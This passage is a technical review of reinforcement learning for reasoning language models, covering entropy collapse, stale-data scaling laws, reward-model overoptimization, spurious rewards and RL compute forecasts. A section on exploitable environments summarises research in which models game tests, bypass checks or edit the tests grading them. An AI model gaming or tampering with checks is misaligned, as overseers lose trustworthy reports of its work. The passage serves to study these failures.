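Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy falls sharply at the start of training unless developers intervene, and that performance levels off as it runs out. They fitted the relation between entropy $H$ and performance $R$ with

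$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants to estimate for each case. At zero entropy the formula gives a ceiling of $b-a$, which they interpret as the performance that the policy can buy with its initial entropy. Cui and colleagues used eleven open models from four families and three algorithms, without a KL penalty. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain.

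The exponential contributes little to this fit, because at low entropy $e^H$ is close to the straight line $1+H$. The starting model in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) had an entropy of 0.3657. If entropy fell from there to zero, about 76% of the gain would come in the first 73% of the fall under the formula, compared with 73% under a straight line. Almost any smooth curve would fit two quantities that change quickly at first and then flatten together. As with Suk and Duan's cumulative alignment, the fit alone doesn't show that one causes the other.

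Cui and colleagues also explain why entropy falls. If an update changes the logit of action $a$ by a small amount $\Delta_a$, the entropy changes by approximately

$$-\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\,\Delta_a\big).$$

Entropy therefore falls when the actions that are already likely gain the most. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, the most likely response also has the fastest-rising logit, and entropy falls at a rate of about 0.049 per unit of learning rate. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance was positive most of the time during training. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) similarly finds that tokens whose updates lower entropy consistently outweigh those whose updates raise it.

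The clipping range affects entropy too. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 study of PPO-style clipping, removed one limit at a time while training on mathematics with true rewards. Entropy was higher without the upper limit on the probability ratio and lower without the lower limit. With the usual range of 0.2, the upper limit removes the incentive to raise a token's probability from 1% beyond 1.2%, but lets a token at 80% rise to 96%. The same reward can therefore produce different entropy curves depending on the clipping limits, which appear in none of the classical proofs.

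### Tests of entropy as a diagnostic

If running out of entropy limits performance, preserving entropy should help. Cui and colleagues proposed two methods that act only on the tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov removes the gradients of some of these tokens, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. The *Recipe* page for the method in the documentation of verl, an open-source training library, gives average gains over GRPO of 2.0% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 6.4% for one with 32 billion.

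*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a later and less favourable comparison, tests six training objectives at 3 and 7 billion parameters and finds no stable relation between entropy and accuracy. A variant called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet scored 61.0% on MATH500 at 3 billion parameters and 71.0% at 7 billion. Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy across five benchmarks at 3 billion parameters, but KL-Cov had the highest at 7 billion. The ranking also depended on the measure. At 7 billion, DAPO scored best on MATH500 with one answer per problem (77.2%), but KL-Cov solved more problems at least once in 64 attempts (94.0% against 92.6%).

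In the Clip-Cov run at 7 billion parameters, accuracy on MATH500 dropped from 60.8% at update 3,600 to 0.2% at update 4,000 and never recovered. Responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with an answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Around the time of the failure, most updates had no differences in reward and no tokens on which Clip-Cov could act. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* suggests that the failure sustained itself, because a policy that almost always fails gets almost no signal to recover. This single run can't show whether Clip-Cov made the failure more likely.

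Entropy collapse also differs from coverage collapse, although both can happen in the same run. Entropy depends only on how the policy spreads its probability, while coverage depends on how much of it goes to the best responses. The two hypothetical policies below show how much the measures can differ on a single prompt.

| Policy | Entropy over whole responses | Response coverage |
|---|---|---|
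| Gives one correct response 99% of the time and one wrong response 1% | 0.06 | 1.01 |
| Spreads almost all its probability evenly over 1,000 mediocre responses and gives the best response one chance in a million | 6.9 | 1,000,000 |

The first policy has almost no entropy because it has nearly converged to the best response, as the global convergence theorems predict. The second policy's entropy would not reveal a problem, but the policy now gives the best response almost no probability. Low entropy makes further change difficult, and *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a result that entropy limits the size of the policy gradient. Whether that matters depends on which response the policy has settled on. To detect coverage collapse, developers would have to measure how often the policy still finds a best response when given many attempts.

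### Stale data and the learning rate

The experiments on entropy mostly vary the objective, but *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) kept it fixed and varied the age of the data and the learning rate. In its asynchronous set-up, the processors that generate responses receive new weights once every $S$ updates, so the data come from a policy that is current just after this synchronisation and $S-1$ updates old just before the next one.

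Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B on 7,500 problems from MATH with a verifier that returned 0 or 1. Every update used 256 prompts with eight responses each. They used ordinary GRPO with clipping at 0.2 and a weak KL penalty, but no other correction for stale data. The table gives the update at which the reward collapsed, meaning that it dropped abruptly and severely. The results were the same for both model sizes.

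| Learning rate $\eta$ | $S=8$ | $S=16$ | $S=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| $2\times10^{-7}$ | No collapse | 160 | 160 |
| $10^{-7}$ | No collapse | No collapse | 320 |

Under the first scaling law, whether a run collapses depends on $S\eta$, the product of the synchronisation interval and the learning rate. Every run with a product of at most $1.6\times10^{-6}$ remained stable, and every run with a product of at least $3.2\times10^{-6}$ collapsed. Further runs of the 3B model at $S=32$ narrowed the boundary to between $2.56\times10^{-6}$ and $3.2\times10^{-6}$. A developer who doubles the synchronisation interval must therefore roughly halve the learning rate.

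The second law gives the time at which an unstable run collapses. In all nine unstable configurations, the number of updates before collapse multiplied by the learning rate was $3.2\times10^{-5}$, whatever the value of $S$. A lower learning rate can therefore postpone a collapse without preventing it. At $S=32$, reducing the rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ moved the collapse from update 32 to update 320. Reward on training and test problems can rise for much of an unstable run, so a developer who stopped the second run at update 300 could conclude that the lower rate had solved the problem. Reducing the rate by another 20%, to $8\times10^{-8}$, took the run across the stability boundary. It lasted about 1,400 updates without collapsing, whereas the second law would have put the collapse of an unstable run at update 400.

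Song and colleagues tested whether the cosine between successive gradients could give early warning of a collapse. The cosine is near 1 when the gradients point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. It stayed elevated for much of the run when training was far above the stability boundary. But in the run at $S=32$ and $\eta=10^{-7}$, it fell to about 0.05, as in a stable run, and rose again only shortly before the collapse, so a low cosine doesn't show that a run is safe.

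The agreement in the table is less exact than it looks. Song and colleagues date a collapse by the first synchronised copy of the policy whose reward has dropped, so at $S=32$ every collapse time is a multiple of 32. Three random seeds gave identical times for the 3B model at $S=32$, but only at that resolution. Every other configuration in the grid used one seed. The grid also has no run with $S=1$, so we can't tell from it how the same learning rates behave with fresh data.

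The added runs with Qwen3-8B used a different set of mathematics problems and only one interval, $S=16$. Three runs, at learning rates of $10^{-6}$, $5\times10^{-7}$ and $2\times10^{-7}$, collapsed after 64, 128 and 320 updates. The number of updates before collapse was again proportional to $1/\eta$, but the constant was $6.4\times10^{-5}$, twice the Llama value. At $10^{-7}$, the model trained for about 800 updates without collapsing. Developers would therefore need to estimate the constant for their own model and set-up. Whether it is independent of $S$ for Qwen3-8B remains untested.

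### The size and direction of the bias

Song and colleagues derive a bound that helps explain the first law. Let $\delta_t$ be the difference between the average gradient on stale data and the average gradient on fresh data, and let $k_t$ be the number of updates since the last synchronisation. Then

$$\lVert\delta_t\rVert\;\le\;C\,U\,k_t\,\eta,$$

where $U$ limits the size of the optimiser's step before multiplication by the learning rate, and $C$ measures how strongly the GRPO update depends on the policy that produced the data. The proof has two steps. The policy can't have moved further than $U k_t\eta$ since the last synchronisation. Under smoothness assumptions, the resulting change in the sampled responses and in their weights is at most proportional to that distance. The bound rises steadily until the next synchronisation and then drops to zero, and its average over a cycle is proportional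 to $(S-1)\eta/2$.

By the same reasoning, the bias shrinks roughly like $1/t$ when the data's age is limited and the learning rate is $1/t$, which is fast enough for Yu and colleagues' convergence theorem.

A bound on the size of the bias can't explain a collapse by itself, because the bias might push the policy back towards where it was. GRPO's normalisation can push in either direction. Suppose a prompt's success rate has risen from 10% to 20% since the last synchronisation. In a large group, the stale data give a standard deviation of 0.3, whereas fresh data would give 0.4, so the update is a third too large and reinforces the recent movement. If the success rate has risen from 80% to 90%, the stale standard deviation is 0.4 instead of 0.3, and the update is a quarter too small. Song and colleagues prove that this effect disappears for groups of two or three responses. Clipping generally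 opposes the recent movement. The net direction for a real model has to be measured, which they list as a test still to do.

### AdamW's normalised steps

To explain the second law, Song and colleagues rely on the optimiser. The classical proofs use plain gradient ascent, in which a gradient half as large produces a step half as long. AdamW, which they used in all their runs, instead changes each weight $\theta$ by

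$$\eta\left(\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}-\lambda\theta\right),$$

where $\hat m$ is a running average of that weight's recent gradients, $\hat v$ is a slower running average of their squares, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of weight decay, a pull towards zero. If the gradient stays constant, the fraction is close to 1 or −1, however small the gradient is.

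Suppose stale data keep pushing the weights in the same direction. In a simplified model of AdamW, a push as strong as the gradient noise moves the weights at 71% of the maximum speed, and a push ten times as strong moves them at 99.5%, so beyond a certain point, more staleness hardly makes the weights move faster. If the policy collapses after its weights have travelled a fixed distance, the number of updates before collapse is that distance divided by the product of the speed and the learning rate. This gives the $1/\eta$ law and explains why $S$ does not appear in it.

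The explanation depends on a persistent drift and a fixed distance, neither of which Song and colleagues measured. It also does not easily account for the table's result at $S=32$ and $\eta=10^{-6}$, where the policy had collapsed by the first synchronisation, after 32 updates on responses from the starting model. Their model of the stability boundary requires the drift to persist from one synchronisation cycle to the next, and this run had only one cycle.

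Mei and colleagues' proof for a constant learning rate and plain REINFORCE's protection against committing too early both depend on updates that shrink as the policy settles on one action. AdamW can break this condition by scaling small gradients back up, along with their noise. If the gradients shrink slowly enough for AdamW's running averages to track them, the logits keep moving at a roughly constant speed and the other actions' probabilities fall exponentially. This resembles updating with the normalised gradient, for which Mei and colleagues proved that sampling can lead to permanent failure.

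With exact gradients, the same property can help. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, plain gradient ascent at first makes the best response rarer. An idealised AdamW, without memory or weight decay, would raise the logits of the two better responses by the same amount, so the best response would gain probability from the first update. With steps of 0.1 in each logit, average reward would reach 0.99 after about 45 updates, compared with roughly 3,000 for plain gradient ascent at a learning rate of 2/5. This advantage may not carry over to a language model, which has no separate logit for each response, because AdamW would rescale weights that the responses share.

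Rescaling also changes the direction of an update. If the gradient is 1 for one weight and 0.01 for another, plain gradient ascent moves almost entirely along the first, while the idealised AdamW moves equally along both, about 44 degrees away from the gradient. Suk and Duan's theorem can cover this because it allows any direction with positive alignment. Most of the other proofs would need new arguments, and momentum and weight decay add further complications. AdamW also doesn't help with prompts whose rewards vary little. As Razin and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper, it normalises the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt that contributes a hundredth as much as another still does so afterwards.

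### Numerical mismatch at zero lag

Song and colleagues' analysis sets the staleness bias to zero immediately after each synchronisation. But their system generated responses with one program and trained the policy with another, so rounding differences could still leave a gap between the two at that point.

The number format affects how large such differences are. Two common formats, BF16 and FP16, use 16 bits per number. BF16 stores 7 bits of the fraction, so neighbouring numbers differ by up to one part in 128. FP16 stores 10, which reduces the spacing to at most one part in 1,024 but leaves a much narrower range of possible values. Rounding errors are therefore about an eighth as large in FP16 as in BF16, if the numbers stay within FP16's range.

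Small errors can add up over a long response. For example, if the two programs' log-probabilities for each token differ by 0.01 in a random direction, the total difference over 1,000 tokens is typically about 0.32, which changes the probability ratio for the whole response by a factor of about 1.4. With errors an eighth as large, the typical factor is about 1.04. If the training program recomputes the old probabilities itself, the ratio it computes starts at exactly 1, so neither clipping nor importance weighting detects the mismatch.

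Rounding may also affect entropy. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) identifies numerical precision and the policy-gradient algorithms themselves as causes of premature entropy collapse. Song and colleagues' experiments can't separate the effects of rounding from those of staleness, because they used the same pair of programs throughout. Their first scaling law shows that the age of the data matters in that system, but a mismatch between the programs may have shifted the stability boundary.

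## Training experiments with imperfect rewards

Training on a proxy reward can fail because the algorithm doesn't raise the proxy, or because it raises the proxy while the true reward stalls or falls. A convergence proof can rule out only the first failure. To tell the two apart, researchers need a second measure of success that isn't used in training.

### Over-optimising a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because human judgements cost too much to collect at every stage of a run. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and Gao and colleagues used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained GPT-3 policies on the proxies using PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and scored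 the results with both the proxy and gold models.

The proxy reward kept climbing, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, the gain in gold reward followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants to estimate for each proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the whole gain is gone at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$. Whatever the constants, the second point lies at $e^2\approx7.4$ times the KL divergence of the first. Gao and colleagues found that the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of updates when there is no penalty. If the curve holds that far, a run that reaches its peak after 1,000 updates has lost everything it gained by about update 2,700.

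Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold rewards, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but not the gold reward, so it affected the gold reward much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend heavily on their settings.

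Independent, normally distributed errors wouldn't produce such a fall, so the proxies' errors can't have been both independent and normally distributed. PPO itself worked as intended in these experiments, in that it kept raising the reward it was given, but that reward was the wrong target.

More recent experiments use larger reward models but mostly replace policy-gradient training with best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. *APLOT* (2025), which proposes a new way of training reward models, scored the chosen responses with a 27-billion-parameter gold model. With responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the gold score under several existing kinds of proxy levelled off or declined once the KL divergence passed 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 19 responses. Under the paper's own proxy, the gold score rose steadily throughout.

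Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the height of the peak depends on the number of comparisons $M$, which Gao and colleagues had varied without finding a clear law. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a policy within KL divergence $K$ of the starting one can gain at most

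$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit applies because a small change in the policy can't raise the average of a normal variable by much. The second applies because $M$ comparisons carry information about at most $2M$ responses, and the best of many normal draws exceeds the average only by the square root of a logarithm. With $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second limit from about $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$, a gain of 37% for 500 times the data.

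They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57.1% for a line in $M$. A line in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the data for that proxy show very slow growth but don't establish the square-root form. The formula also predicts a plateau, not a decline. The gold reward can fall only if the proxy misjudges the responses it ranks highest.

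Aouad and colleagues also reweighted a fixed pool of responses by the exponential of the proxy reward, which gives the optimum under a KL penalty on that pool without gradient steps. The peak followed the same law. Slow or unstable training therefore can't explain the limit on gold reward here, since optimising the penalised proxy perfectly leads to the same limit. They leave tests with policy training to future work.

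### Accuracy gains from random and wrong rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on rewards that carried little or no information about correctness. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 49.4% by the amounts below.

| Response earns a reward of 1 if | Gain after 300 updates, in points |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| its answer matches the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
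| its answer matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it contains an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The wrong answers were the ones the starting model gave most often. For the random reward, setting the probability of a 1 to values from 0.001 to 0.7 always led to gains of about 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds.

The gains depended strongly on the model family. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with every reward except the random one. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random and wrong rewards, and both OLMo models improved significantly only with correct rewards. The gains also varied by test. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than any of the models'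 training data, every reward except the correct one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to a behavior learned in pretraining. Before reinforcement learning, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses contained Python code, which the model couldn't run. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. Random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 points, or nearly half of the gain. Forcing the model to open its response with a sentence about using Python, without any reinforcement learning, raised accuracy by 15 points. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

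### Clipping, memorised problems and model strength

The habit explains what changed, but not why coin-toss rewards would favour it. GRPO subtracts the group mean from each reward, so if most of the rewarded responses are correct, most of the penalised ones are too. The correctness of the rewarded responses therefore doesn't explain the effect. On the first update after sampling, the average reward gradient is exactly zero.

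In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement under random rewards to clipping. On later steps with the same batch, the upper clipping limit allows the probabilities of likely tokens to rise more than those of rare ones, so random rewards may on balance strengthen the policy's existing tendencies. In their main comparison, the run with clipping improved, and none of three ways of removing clipping reproduced the improvement within 650 updates. Further runs without clipping varied widely with the random seed, and some improved by chance.

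Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with similar settings and found nearly the opposite. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the objective was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio doesn't rule out the clipping explanation, because with random rewards the unclipped part is mostly noise, which partly cancels over hundreds of updates, whereas a small correction that always goes in the same direction adds up. The runs without clipping are better evidence against the explanation, although both groups found that such runs vary a lot.

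Chen and colleagues also found that entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, and that accuracy could improve in either case. They explain the improvement by arguing that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. For a group of $G$ responses of which $n$ are correct, they compare the total advantage that the correct responses should receive with the total they receive when coin tosses set the rewards. The expected loss is $n(G-n)/G$. With 12 correct responses out of 16, the loss is 3, but the total under correct rewards is also 3, so the coin tosses remove the entire signal on average. A stronger model loses less only because its total under correct rewards is smaller. This can explain why its accuracy fluctuates less during training, but not why it rises.

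Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered correctly in 53.6%. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2% correctly. Wu and colleagues then trained on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards gave steady gains, random rewards made training unstable without reliable improvement, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly lowered accuracy.

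The first result makes MATH-500 a poor test for this model. The second is harder to interpret, because long arithmetic expressions are not only newer to the model than competition problems but also a different kind of task, and an approach that helps with one may not help with the other. Memorisation also doesn't explain how random rewards would lead a policy to its memorised answers.

Chen and colleagues object that a version of Llama-3.1-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, also improved with random rewards. Without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 updates, before its gradients exploded around update 150. But they also report signs that both its base model and its teacher had prior exposure to MATH-500, so the result shows that the effect isn't limited to Qwen but doesn't rule out memorisation. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have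 been exposed to the test, didn't improve as much, which suggests that memorisation alone isn't enough to produce the gain.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) removes the questions as well, training an OLMo-2 model with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens. The strings appeared either alone or after an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. After 500 updates, accuracy differed sharply between the two versions, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The instruction evidently matters even when there is no problem to solve, which fits the idea that random updates can strengthen whatever behaviour a prompt already brings out. Gupta and Joshi consider it an open question which explanation is right, because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

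### Why higher accuracy is not convergence

Under a coin-toss reward, every policy has an expected reward of 0.5, so every policy is optimal, including the starting one. A global convergence theorem therefore holds trivially before the first update and implies nothing about accuracy. The 21.4-point rise in accuracy can't be progress on the stated reward, because training can't increase the expected reward.

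The optimal policy for the wrong-answer reward gives the chosen wrong answer to every training problem. A policy that converged to this optimum would have zero accuracy on those problems, so better results on MATH-500 must come from side effects through the shared weights. Shao and colleagues suggest that training rewards largely sound reasoning, because many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones, and that it rewards only responses that state an answer the checker can read. The box reward is even easier to maximise, because a box with any content earns full marks. In both cases, a developer would have to plot the reward used in training, rather than test accuracy, to tell whether training had converged.

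Part of the rise may not require training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post on the same experiments, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt, with no change to the weights. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that anyone claiming reinforcement learning improves reasoning should at least show a larger gain than the model gets from seeing a few worked examples. Comparisons between algorithms have a similar problem, because an algorithm that seems to learn faster from the reward may only be bringing out an existing habit sooner.

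### Forecasts of random outcomes

Even a correct reward can lead to the wrong policy if the algorithm doesn't follow its gradient. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained policies to forecast the probability of an event, such as the success of an experiment. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the forecast equals the true probability, so a policy that maximised it would be calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 70% chance would happen 70% of the time.

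The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden probability. The policy had a separate parameter for each combination of category and forecast. In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B forecast whether disabling a particular gene would strongly affect cells, with outcomes taken from real experiments. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies.

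| Algorithm | Calibration error, artificial data | Calibration error, gene data | Accuracy, artificial / gene data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% / 67% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% / 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 75% / 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 75% / 67% |

On the artificial data, the model trained with GRPO forecast 99%, the highest value available, for every category with a true probability above 50%, and 1% for every category below. Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, so it did not reveal the problem.

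Suppose, for example, that an event has a 70% chance of happening, and that half of the forecasts in a group are 0.7 and half are 0.99. The average reward is about −0.61 for the honest forecast and −1.39 for the overconfident one, whose reward is very low when the event doesn't happen. But all the forecasts in a group are scored against the same outcome, and when a group contains just two rewards in equal numbers, GRPO turns them into advantages of exactly 1 and −1. The overconfident forecast's large loss when the event doesn't happen therefore counts only as much as its small gain when it does, and its average advantage is $0.7-0.3=0.4$.

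The same thing happens when a policy has nearly settled on one forecast. Let the true probability be $p$, and let the forecasts cluster around $q$ with a small standard deviation $s$. Raising a forecast slightly improves the reward at a rate of $1/q$ if the event happens and worsens it at a rate of $1/(1-q)$ if it doesn't. The rewards in a group then have a standard deviation of about $s/q$ or $s/(1-q)$, depending on the outcome. The average push on the forecast is

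$$\frac pq-\frac{1-p}{1-q}\quad\text{without the division, and}\quad \frac{p}{s}-\frac{1-p}{s}=\frac{2p-1}{s}\quad\text{with it.}$$

The first expression is zero at $q=p$, so training can settle on the true probability. The second doesn't contain $q$, so if $p$ is above one half, it pushes the forecast up however high it already is. Bereket and Leskovec derive a general approximation with the same two standard deviations and show by simulation that the bias gets worse as the policy becomes more overconfident.

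Here, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation moves the optimum on every prompt whose outcome is uncertain, whereas with 0-or-1 rewards for fixed correct answers it left the optimum on a single prompt unchanged. PPO and RLOO avoid the problem because neither does this division. Clipping made almost no difference, even with a range as narrow as 0.001. GRPO converged in the artificial experiment but did not maximise the stated reward, because its update follows a different objective.

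### Environments built to be exploited

Researchers who study reward hacking often build a flaw into the training environment so that they know which behaviour to look for. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses 103 programming problems whose tests the researchers made incorrect. An honest solution fails such a test, but a program can pass by avoiding the checks or reproducing their expected outputs. Nearly all reward is therefore evidence of hacking, and rising reward means that optimisation is succeeding on the wrong target.

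A standard run there lasts only 24 updates and visits each problem about once, so hacking can spread between problems only through the shared weights. A model that learns to hack can also misbehave outside programming. *Shallow Beliefs* tests whether about 56,000 synthetic documents that describe hacking as compatible with good behaviour can prevent this, and concludes that they don't.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives the policy permission to change the tests that grade it but does not prompt it to do so. The paper stresses that ordinary systems rarely allow this and that withdrawing the permission would be the simpler fix. If the environment resets after every response, a response that tampers with the tests is just another response with a fixed, high reward. The policy-gradient identity therefore applies unchanged, even though the reward may seem to change during training.

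*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts for language models small grid puzzles that were first designed to test the safety of other reinforcement learners. It finds that reinforcement learning doesn't correct the models' failures on proxy rewards, and suggests that better exploration or better assignment of credit to individual actions may not be enough either. This fits the theory, because more exploration helps a policy find high proxy rewards, whether or not they reflect the intended goal.

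Gupta and Joshi identify three factors that affect whether hacking emerges: the structure of the verifier's errors, the starting policy, and the training conditions, which include the length of training, any regularisation and how much reward honest solutions can get. A policy too weak to produce an exploit never gets rewarded for one. In one study that they cite, Llama-3.1-8B resisted hacking even after the researchers had primed it to hack, whereas Qwen models of similar size did not. The rate of hacking in one of these environments is therefore specific to the model and set-up. When the tests are wrong and honest solutions get no reward, the training conditions are also at their most favourable to hacking, so the rates there probably overstate how often the same model would hack in an ordinary environment.

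*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two finished models from the same family on the same tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went through extensive reinforcement learning, hacked substantially more often than DeepSeek-V3. The comparison links hacking to this kind of reinforcement learning, but it can't show when during training the behaviour appeared or which rewards produced it.

Repairing a reward after a policy has learned to hack it is a separate problem from preventing the hack. *Shallow Beliefs* trains control models from the start in a version of its environment without the flaws, which isolates the effect of the flaws but doesn't test whether a policy that has already learned to hack would recover once developers fixed them. The timing of the repair probably matters a great deal, because GRPO gets a reward gradient only from groups whose responses earn different rewards. Suppose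 developers fix a verifier so that an exploit earns 0 instead of 1. If half of the policy's responses use the exploit and most of the others are correct, nearly every group of 16 contains both kinds, and GRPO gets a strong signal against the exploit. If 99.9% of responses use it, about 98% of groups contain only exploits and produce no reward gradient.

A KL penalty towards the original model would still pull such a policy back, since the penalty doesn't depend on differences in reward. Developers could also restart from a checkpoint saved before the exploit spread, if they noticed the exploit in time to know which checkpoint to use.

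## What large training runs show

A large training run can take tens of thousands of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one hour of work by one processor), so developers would like to predict its final result early. They can't use the theorems for this, because the bounds depend on quantities that nobody can measure during training. Some developers instead extrapolate from the reward curve.

### Forecasting reward from the first half of a run

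Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this approach. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with a verifier. Every 100 updates, they measured its success rate on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, with 16 responses to each. They then fitted the curve

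$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $C$ is the compute used so far and $R_0$ is the starting success rate. $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

Khatri and colleagues' longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 updates. A curve fitted to data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the second half of the run stayed close to the extrapolated curve. A run with Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, also followed a forecast from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings within 0.015 of their average, so the researchers treat differences of up to 0.02 as noise.

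These forecasts covered only a small part of the improvement. According to the fitted curve, the longest run had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The Scout run went from 90% to 98% of its total gain. The forecasts were still informative, because either run could have collapsed in that time, as runs with other recipes did. The estimated ceiling also depends on the type of curve fitted. A power law fitted to the same data from the longest run gave a ceiling of 1.0, or 0.74 when the fit began at 5,000 GPU-hours.

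### Which choices raised the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues first changed one part of a basic recipe at a time. The largest gain with a published figure came from computing the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The added precision reduces the mismatch between the generating and training programs.

Replacing the clipped objective with CISPO, which was introduced with MiniMax-M1, also raised the ceiling substantially. CISPO keeps the gradients that clipping would drop and multiplies them by the probability ratio, up to a cap. Changing that cap from 4 to 8 made little difference, but the ceiling under DAPO's clipped objective depended heavily on its upper clipping limit.

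Other choices mattered less. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation of each group, by that of the whole batch, or not at all gave similar results, although in theory these versions optimize different objectives. Khatri and colleagues write in their abstract that the way the system handles stale data mainly affects speed, but in an appendix they write that it also affects the ceiling.

The ScaleRL recipe combines the best options. When each choice was undone in turn, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, no single reversal moved the ceiling by more than the margin of error, not even the return to lower precision. The effect of a choice on the ceiling therefore depends on the rest of the recipe. The table shows changes that did affect the finished recipe's ceiling.

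| ScaleRL run | Fitted ceiling | GPU-hours to half of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: 8 billion parameters, batch size 768, up to 14,000 tokens | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Batch size 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 |

The larger batch and the longer responses both look worse early in training, because the model needs about four times as much compute to reach half of its total gain. A developer who compared the recipes after 3,000 GPU-hours would probably choose the one with the lower ceiling.

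### Why a predictable plateau is not a global optimum

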